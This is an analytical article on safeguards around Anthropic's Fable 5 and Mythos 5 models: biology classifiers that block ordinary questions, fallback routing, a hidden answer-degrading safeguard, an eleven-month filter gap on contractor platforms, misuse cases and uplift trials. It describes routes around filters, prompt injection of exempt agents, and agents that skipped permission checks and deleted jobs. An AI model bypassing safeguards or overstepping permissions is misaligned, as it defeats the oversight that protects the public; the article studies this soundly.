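On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has broad filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same weights with some of those filters lifted, and only vetted organizations could use it. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its launch post that the safeguards distinguish the two models, which is why they have separate names.

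The release is close to an experiment on where refusals come from. A difference in refusals between two different models could come from their knowledge, refusal training or filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same knowledge and refusal training, so if Mythos answers a request that Fable's system blocks, the filter is almost certainly the cause, apart from chance variation between replies.

### What the comparison can separate

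Suppose a researcher sends the same biology request to Fable 5 and to a version of Mythos 5 with the biology filter lifted. The researcher also switches off fallback, so no other model answers in Fable's place.

| Fable 5 | Mythos 5 without the biology filter | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Model answers | Neither layer stops the request |
| Filter blocks | Model answers | Only the filter stops it |
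| Filter blocks | Model refuses | Either layer would stop it |
| Model refuses | Model refuses | Training stops it, and a filter might have caught an answer |

The comparison is most useful for requests in the second row, which probably include a lot of ordinary laboratory work. A plain request for a biological weapon would probably fall in one of the last two rows, because Mythos keeps its refusal training. To learn what the model would say without that training, testers would need a version with the refusals removed, like the ones the Apertus developers made.

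Mythos 5 also keeps some filters, and which ones depends on the customer. Its first users were partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organizations that defend critical software, and they got it with only the cybersecurity filters removed. Anthropic planned a separate arrangement for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters left in place.

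The clearest published result of this kind is about hacking. Anthropic ran four sets of cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, and the model made no progress on any of them. Yet Anthropic says the same weights, under the name Mythos 5, have the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. The filters must account for nearly all of that difference, at least when nobody tries to get past them, as in these tests. The launch post gives no comparable result for biological weapons requests.

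Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of both models in September 2026, reports a smaller difference. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The filters sent some of Fable's tasks to weaker models, which probably lowered its score, although some of the gap could be chance.

### From a flagged request to another model's answer

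As with other Claude models, the classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, memory and search results. If a classifier flags any of it, the system usually sends the request to a model from the less capable Opus tier.

At launch, the fallback model was always Claude Opus 4.8. The choice now depends on the subject, according to Anthropic's help page for the Fable models. Claude Opus 5 handles requests about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still handles those about offensive hacking. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning have no fallback and fail.

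The Opus models also have trained refusals and filters, but their biology filters are much narrower than Fable's. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has similar biology safeguards to Opus 4.8 and doesn't pass biology questions to a fallback model. A harmless question that triggers Fable's filter should therefore get an answer from Opus 5. A plain request for a weapon may also go to Opus 5, but its training or filter should stop it. Fable's biology filter thus mostly determines which model handles a request, and a person who asks Fable for a weapon may get a refusal written by Opus.

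In Claude's apps, users see a notice when the model switches, and the conversation stays with Opus until they change it back. The filter may then trigger again, because the text that set it off is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, have to turn fallback on, or they get only an empty response after a block. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or list up to three themselves, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The response then identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. If a filter stops a reply that is already streaming to the user, the fallback model receives the text written so far and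 continues it.

Only a filter can trigger this fallback. If Fable writes a refusal, the system doesn't pass the request to Opus, so a fallback is good evidence that a filter acted. A refusal without a fallback is harder to interpret. Anthropic's page on streaming refusals lists the model's own refusals separately from filter blocks, but Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5 says that both arrive with the stop reason "refusal". By that account, developers have to check the field that gives the policy area to see whether a filter was responsible.

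The record of handovers is also incomplete. After a fallback, the API stores the choice for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation directly to the weaker model. This avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Those later replies have no handover marker, so a developer who counts markers will underestimate how often Opus answers.

This caused trouble for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. A published score for "Fable 5" could therefore combine the work of two models. Anthropic's system card for the models reports that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the filters didn't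 act, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

### A block on nearly all biology

Anthropic's earlier biology filters covered a narrow set of questions related to weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic redirected most biology and chemistry requests because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the new model was much better at real scientific tasks.

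In one example, Anthropic tested its models on adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells for gene therapy. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic hadn't trained for the task, did better than specialized protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. However, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test shows that the models are useful for one step but doesn't show that they can design a whole virus.

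The launch filter also caught questions that could hardly help anyone do harm. According to Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that it redirected "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer to Opus 4.8. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*).

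A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter acted at the start of new Claude Code sessions, even when the only message was "Hello". The classifiers check more than the user's message, so files or instructions about disease that the tool had loaded in the background could have triggered them.

Anthropic had warned users to expect mistakes. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

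Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback at all. This is compatible with the filter being nearly unusable for biologists. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 3% of sessions involve biology, and that the filters interrupt 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall share of interrupted sessions would be

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.037

or 3.7%. Anthropic could truthfully say that 96% of sessions were unaffected, while nine in ten of the biology sessions were interrupted.

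Even so, 5% is a high ceiling by the standards of Anthropic's earlier filters. The probe-based system for CBRN weapons flagged about 0.05% of requests in its trial on live traffic. The difference gives some idea of how much broader the new filters were, though the figures aren't directly comparable, since one session can contain many requests and the Fable figure also covers hacking and attempts to copy the model.

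### Rewriting the boundary

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier about two months later. The company first described harmless uses in much more detail in the classifier's constitution and asked experts inside and outside Anthropic for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's developer platform on August 6, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow.

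Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology fallbacks across its products as a whole. If the launch filter would have redirected 100 biology requests, the new one would redirect about 15 from the same traffic. Those 15 should include most of the harmful and dual-use requests, since the new filter still generally flags them. By the company's later standard, roughly 85 of the original 100 were requests it was willing to let Fable answer.

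In its September announcement, Anthropic describes the improvement slightly differently, saying the filters act 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. People with ordinary health questions gained most. If the 85% figure covers only elementary requests, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less, because a virologist's requests would still trigger the filter as often as before.

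The new filter still blocks some requests that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. Anthropic describes a range of content from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research near the harmful end. The filter's boundary sits slightly inside the harmless part of that range, so requests close to dual-use research also trigger the filter.

An example with invented scores shows why a company might want such a margin. Suppose dual-use requests normally score at least 0.7, and a skilled attacker can lower a request's score by 0.3 by disguising it. A threshold of 0.7 would miss the disguised request. A threshold of 0.4 would catch it, but would also block every harmless question that scores between 0.4 and 0.7, such as a question about mitochondria that scored 0.5.

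Retraining the classifier can let more harmless questions through without a change in the threshold. If the new classifier gives the mitochondria question a score of 0.1, the question gets through and the disguised request still doesn't. But Anthropic also says its boundary has moved closer to the dual-use content, so some of the improvement may have come from a thinner margin. The August post doesn't give the rate of missed harmful requests before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

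Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier acting on content outside the scope of its rules. Dual-use research is within that scope, so when the filter redirects a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question, it is working as intended and the redirection does not count as a false positive. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. That can be true even if the filter remains a serious obstacle for people who study viruses.

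### The argument over releasing early

Anthropic defends the crude filter by saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months. The rewritten biology filter arrived 58 days after launch, which is consistent with that estimate. During that time programmers, analysts and most other users could work with a stronger model, although US export controls interrupted access for part of the summer, as the journalist Graham Turner reported. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8 for biology, as they would have if Anthropic had waited.

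On this comparison, biologists lost little because of the filter. They had a better model for their other work, though false alarms sometimes interrupted it. Their complaint is stronger if Fable's filter is compared with the narrower ones Anthropic had used before, since a filter like those would have let Fable answer nearly all of their questions from the first day.

Whether a narrow filter would have been safe depends on how much uplift the model gives. In August, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology. The company was more cautious in the model's system card, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. It thought the model could not replace human experts in developing chemical or biological weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether the model could enable people with undergraduate-level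 technical knowledge to develop them. Given that uncertainty, a temporary block on mitochondria questions seems acceptable. Keeping the block in place for months is harder to justify for researchers who are developing treatments, because delaying their work also does harm.

The angriest criticism was about another safeguard that Fable 5 launched with, which covered requests about building advanced AI models. When a classifier flagged such a request, Fable still answered and the user saw no notice, but the system made the answer worse by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or adjusting a small number of its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and argued that a visible limit would help adversaries learn how to avoid it.

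Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, called this "secret sabotage". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to the underhand way he was losing access to the best models. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic's own staff worked without the limit, which would widen their lead over independent researchers. Within about a day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible and use a fallback instead. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

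The biology filter never worked this way, but the episode matters to anyone trying to find the cause of a refusal or poor answer. A visible fallback lets the user discount the reply or ask elsewhere, but with the hidden method, a weak answer would have looked like a limit of the model's knowledge. The hidden method would also have spoiled the comparison with Mythos on those requests, because the two systems would no longer have run the same model in the same way.

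*Behold Mythos!* called it reasonable to offer a restricted model and a filtered public one while security teams prepared for the new capabilities. But it objected to limits on AI development, even visible ones, because they stop customers from building products that might compete with Anthropic's. Limits on virology have no obvious commercial motive of this kind.

### Access for vetted life scientists

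The August rewrite did little to help professional biologists. Under Fable 5.2, the current version, Anthropic still redirects a large share of requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed after scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A filter that reads only the text would have trouble separating such work from an attempt to make a weapon, especially if the attacker described it as vaccine research. Information about the person making the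 request can help distinguish the two.

Anthropic uses that information in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Organizations that apply and pass get access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for internal research, with filters that permit more biology. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1 through the program, and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. Access was then by invitation and limited to selected US organizations, according to R&D World. Anthropic now invites life science researchers to apply, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

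Participants still get a filtered model. In June, Anthropic spoke of removing the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users. By September, it described safeguards designed for professional research, with all the others still in place. This is similar to OpenAI's vetted access for biologists. Keeping some filters makes sense because someone with a genuine laboratory job could still misuse the model.

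Scientists outside the programme may be missing a lot. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins intended to bind to 12 chosen targets, a common early step in making a drug, and nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic says is typical in the field. The company had also used Mythos and Opus models for earlier protein-design work, reported in *Claude accelerates protein design*, when it was blocking life science research in its most capable model and had not yet launched an access programme for scientists. Howard's objection about AI research applies here too, because Anthropic's own scientists could use abilities that outside scientists could not.

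Anthropic has since put broad classifiers similar to Fable's on Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that it judged more capable in biology than Opus 5. An unvetted virologist who sends a dual-use question to either Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 will therefore usually get a reply from Opus 5.

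## Eleven months of traffic without Anthropic's biology filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on one large source of traffic, the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and judge its replies. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026 in the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose.

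About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is an average of about 2,660 per person.

Developers use such judgements, called human feedback, in preference training. Some contractors also do red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave so the developer can find its weaknesses. The vast majority of Anthropic's contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they could ask whatever a customer could.

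### One setting that turned off two safeguards

The cause was a software setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off the classifiers' blocking. A developer might want such a setting to measure what a model knows about pathogens, for example, which is hard to do if a filter keeps cutting off the answers. But traffic from the feedback platforms also carried the setting, so the system treated outside firms' employees as Anthropic staff.

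The setting also turned off logging. Anthropic said that an exchange the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If only the blocking had been off, reviewers could still have seen alarms from the platforms and asked why nothing was stopping those exchanges. With both off, the platforms produced no alarms, so reviewers had no alarms to distinguish this traffic from harmless traffic.

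An absence of alarms is suspicious in this much traffic. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's December 2025 trial on live traffic, 133 million exchanges would have produced roughly 66,500 alarms. The true number could have been quite different, since contractors' work differs from customers' questions, but it would not have been zero. A simple count of alarms from each source of traffic might have exposed the problem within days.

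There was also no sudden change for anyone to notice, because the feedback platforms had lacked these safeguards since Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025.

The company's bounty programme could not have found the gap either, because its participants attacked systems where the filters were running. Cunningham and colleagues published the filters' failure rates in January 2026, while the gap was still open. Those rates may be accurate for the traffic the filters screened, but they don't apply to traffic that never reached a filter.

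### Who had the access

Anthropic lets some users work without these classifiers. It says it vets these users by hand, checking that each user's organization is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists this vetting among the protections for its more capable models.

The contractors had similar access without that vetting. The outside vendors that employed them did the checking, but Anthropic writes that many of them had no screening that could keep out "even CB-1 threat actors". This label appears to refer to the first of the company's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons, which covers the less capable attackers, individuals or small groups with limited resources.

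Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have been good cover, because red-teamers' work includes asking for things the model should refuse.

A few contractors did misuse their position, though apparently not to make weapons. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that they had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software call a model directly. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Mythos Preview was available to them for about two weeks without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It says nobody obtained model weights or customer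 data.

On both routes, the main safeguard against a contractor getting a dangerous answer was the model's own refusal training. A plain request for a biological weapon would probably have failed. Someone with a good jailbreak would have had a much better chance, since refusal training alone stopped only 14% of the sophisticated attacks in Anthropic's 2025 test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may resist more, but developers also use feedback platforms to test models whose training isn't finished, and these may refuse less reliably than the versions customers get.

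### Reading the transcripts afterwards

Because no alarms had been logged, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Another 378 came from planned red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

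This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts. It is less reassuring about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker who had taken Anthropic's suggested route would have left traces. If 10 of those had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 43% of the time, and if only one had been, the sample would have left it out 92% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been modest work for a company of Anthropic's size, although a reviewer might still have struggled to tell an attacker's questions from a tester's.

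The review could also have missed harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 never flagged. According to The Next Web, the screening covered what people wrote, and a disguised request can look harmless until someone reads the answer.

The standard for "high risk" seems to have been strict, too. The 1,197 figure is far below the 66,500 alarms an ordinary filter might have raised, even allowing for transcripts that contain many exchanges. A strict standard makes sense when people have to read the results, but it leaves out borderline questions that the filter would have blocked.

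The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of stored transcripts for cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the open internet. These evaluations also ran without the safeguards that come with released models. One of the four cases dated from January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

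Such a search is impossible if nobody has kept the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some customers' data, so if a similar gap had affected them, the company could not have checked afterwards what they had asked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, says Anthropic now wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. The main argument is that weapons development may show up only across many requests that look harmless one at a time. Thirty days would help with that but would not be enough to investigate an eleven-month gap.

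### A corrected rating

In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now says that assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating for that period to low.

Anthropic changed the rating even though it found no misuse, because the rating depends on how confident it can be that its safeguards are running. It had just learned that one could be missing for most of a year without anyone noticing. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". The reasoning is sound because the processes that missed the gap on the feedback platforms presumably covered other routes as well.

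Anthropic has said little publicly about what it changed to prevent a repeat. The unfiltered period ended in April 2026, and the company says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, which could mean rivals have no such gaps, haven't looked for them, or have found some and not disclosed them.

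### How much harm the gap could have done

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The gap affected only the feedback platforms, so customers' conversations kept their filters. Most of the contractors' conversations were also short, and Anthropic argues that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but doubts that short conversations are safe. Someone who has already done most of the work might be stuck on one or two problems, and a single good answer could make a large difference. The danger of short conversations depends on whether would-be attackers mostly lack a few specific pieces of knowledge or general guidance, which takes a long time to provide.

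Conversation length is also an imperfect measure of sustained use, because a contractor with 2,660 exchanges could have spread a project over hundreds of short conversations. Reviewing each account's whole history would be a better test than reading flagged transcripts one by one.

Even so, Anthropic is probably right that nothing terrible happened. Very few people want to make such weapons, and most contractors were presumably doing the tasks they were paid for. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still says that a gap of this length in a critical control, which also stopped its own logging, is "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

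Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing the failure, and is less troubled by the mistake than by how long it lasted and how many people it affected. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any, rather than used a jailbreak.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the biology findings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of these reports but had not done so by August. In October, the evaluation organization METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it covers only the section on models acting against their developers' intentions and relies solely on Anthropic's own account.

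### Routes a filter doesn't cover

An average can hide a gap like this one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it screens, and that 2% of all harmful exchanges take a route it doesn't screen. Its overall recall is

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

or 93%, which looks almost as good as before. But an attacker who knows about the open route can send every request through it, and for that person the filter's recall is zero. Improving the classifier from 95% to 99% would make no difference.

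The UK AI Security Institute found a related problem in OpenAI's safeguards, where configuration flaws also let content bypass the filters.

Some routes lack filters by design. In February 2026, Anthropic still offered Claude Sonnet 4 with lighter protections, which included refusal training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities but not the real-time classifiers required for its stronger models. The company judged Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker than those models in biology and chemistry. Relying mainly on trained refusal is easier to justify when a model could give less help with a weapon, as long as the developer made that choice knowingly.

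Exempt AI agents are another possible route. An agent working inside a company may have permission to run without the classifiers, and an outsider might try to hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One of its arguments is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could use them for free computing, so there is already a strong incentive to try, and no large operation of this kind is known to have succeeded. That is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence that a single attacker who needs only a few answers would fail.

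Monitoring that only records what happens has the same limitation. In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents that skipped their permission checks, and these were unmonitored too. One of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic can't confirm that it was a mistake because there is no monitoring record. Anthropic found out that the agents were running only because the jobs had disappeared.

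## Five cases of risky biology by working scientists

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It believes nobody else has published such evidence about their own products. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) leaves out the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. Anthropic could not establish what any of them intended and does not claim that they meant harm.

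### What the filters stopped

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could help vaccine developers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

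Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI developers, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this and later helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs.

Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says its filters kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the older model that ran without real-time biology classifiers. The company estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. If so, the filters didn't stop the research, but they did some good by denying the researcher a much better assistant.

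The filters did not block the other three projects. In one, a customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic traced the account's logins to a network it had already banned.

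The remaining cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for redesigning them, and said the goal was to find new painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says its classifier largely allowed both projects by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

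The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* could mislead readers about these cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in three of the five cases its filters had blocked little or nothing. In the two toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the researchers had used Claude from unsupported countries. A scientist doing the same work somewhere Anthropic sells Claude would not have broken that rule.

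Anthropic chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common such work is. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

### Two laboratories, one question

A content filter scores text. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may both want to know how a virus evades the immune system, and they may ask about it in the same words. The odds that a request comes from a weapons programme, after someone has read it, are

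odds before reading × P(text | weapons programme) / P(text | vaccine laboratory)

where P(text | weapons programme) is the probability that a weapons programme would write that text. If both kinds of laboratory are equally likely to write it, the fraction is 1 and reading the request changes nothing. If one such request in 10,000 came from a weapons programme, the chance would still be one in 10,000 after the most careful reading.

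A classifier can therefore estimate only how dangerous the answer would be if misused. A company that relies on that estimate has to choose between refusing honest biologists and helping the occasional dishonest one. Anthropic likewise concludes that no classifier can allow the beneficial uses while blocking the harmful ones when the science is this technical.

Asking users about their purpose may not help either, even if they answer honestly. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help, the question would have seemed reasonable and the scientist would have been sincere about its purpose.

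### What an account can reveal

Evidence from outside a single exchange can change the odds that the work is for weapons, even when the text doesn't. In the chikungunya case this evidence was the military institute, and in one of the toxin cases it was the instruction to keep the reports vague. Suppose that a military affiliation is 5 times as common in weapons work as in vaccine work, and that an instruction to disguise the agents is 20 times as common. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 100, raising a 1-in-10,000 chance of weapons work to about 1%. These figures are invented, but they suggest why such evidence can justify a closer look but not an accusation.

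People hid their location in at least four of the five cases. This is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems, because anyone who wants to use Claude from an unsupported country has to hide their location, whatever their work.

A long record also helps reviewers when no single message looks alarming. In a cybersecurity case from the same publication, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one malware developer, but it was less consistent when the work came as small tasks that each looked harmless. The bird flu researcher's thousands of messages showed a research programme that a reviewer could not have inferred from a single message.

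A company has to keep people's conversations to see such patterns. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Claude Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The reseller platform in the chikungunya case avoided this kind of scrutiny by using a service that retained no data.

The burden of this monitoring falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. Scientists tell chatbots about unpublished results and grant ideas, and a record of those conversations is valuable to competitors and thieves. Anthropic learned of state-supported research from what the toxin researchers told Claude. Such accidental disclosures are useful warnings for governments, as Anthropic says, but they also show how much a provider can learn about any laboratory that uses its model. Because Anthropic shares some findings with authorities, an honest researcher who is wrongly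 suspected could face consequences well beyond a closed account.

Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) also favours vetted access, which the company can withdraw. Vetting should work well against impostors, but it's less clear how it would handle the scientists in these cases, several of whom had real posts at credible institutions. To turn them away, a company would have to judge both the laboratory and the government behind it.

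John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is uncomfortable that companies make such judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

### What a withheld answer is worth to a novice

Blocking an answer prevents harm only if the person could not have caused that harm without it. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which some participants use a model and others have only the internet. These trials used to be rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven AI companies and reports a trial on biological weapons at only one, Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people.

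The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials and no instructions beyond the goals.

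Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

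The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That estimate gives a rough value for a withheld answer. If a model makes success R times as likely, the share of successes that would not have happened without it is

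1 − 1/R

With R at 1.42, this is about 30%, which is the share of successes a perfect filter would have prevented. At the top of the range the share is 62%, and at the bottom the models hindered users more than they helped them.

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with models would finish, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40%, even though they knew the work best. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

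Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The table shows average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
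| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large gain. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

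The long virology task is the exception. The models did not help with it, probably because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding and combining published information. However, the result is less reliable because the task's instructions contained a mistake and the models refused some requests.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the questions tested general laboratory knowledge that a narrow weapons filter should allow, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which had Anthropic's stricter biology protections.

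The two studies disagree about how much models help novices, but they measured different things. A novice can copy a correct answer into a form without understanding it, but in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look unhealthy or that the model has named the wrong reagent. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such a high score evidently did not make the model equally useful to a beginner in the laboratory.

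Newer models, which neither study tested, may have narrowed that gap. A small trial in November 2026 compared two recent models on a written plan for reconstructing a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's own Beam nor Kimi K3, a rival model, gives novices material help. But the trial can't rule out much. According to the report, its sample was small and contained a large outlier, and its result was not statistically significant.

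### What it is worth to a trained biologist

The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had training and colleagues, and some had laboratories, so a trial in which beginners struggle to use a pipette is weak evidence of what these scientists could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

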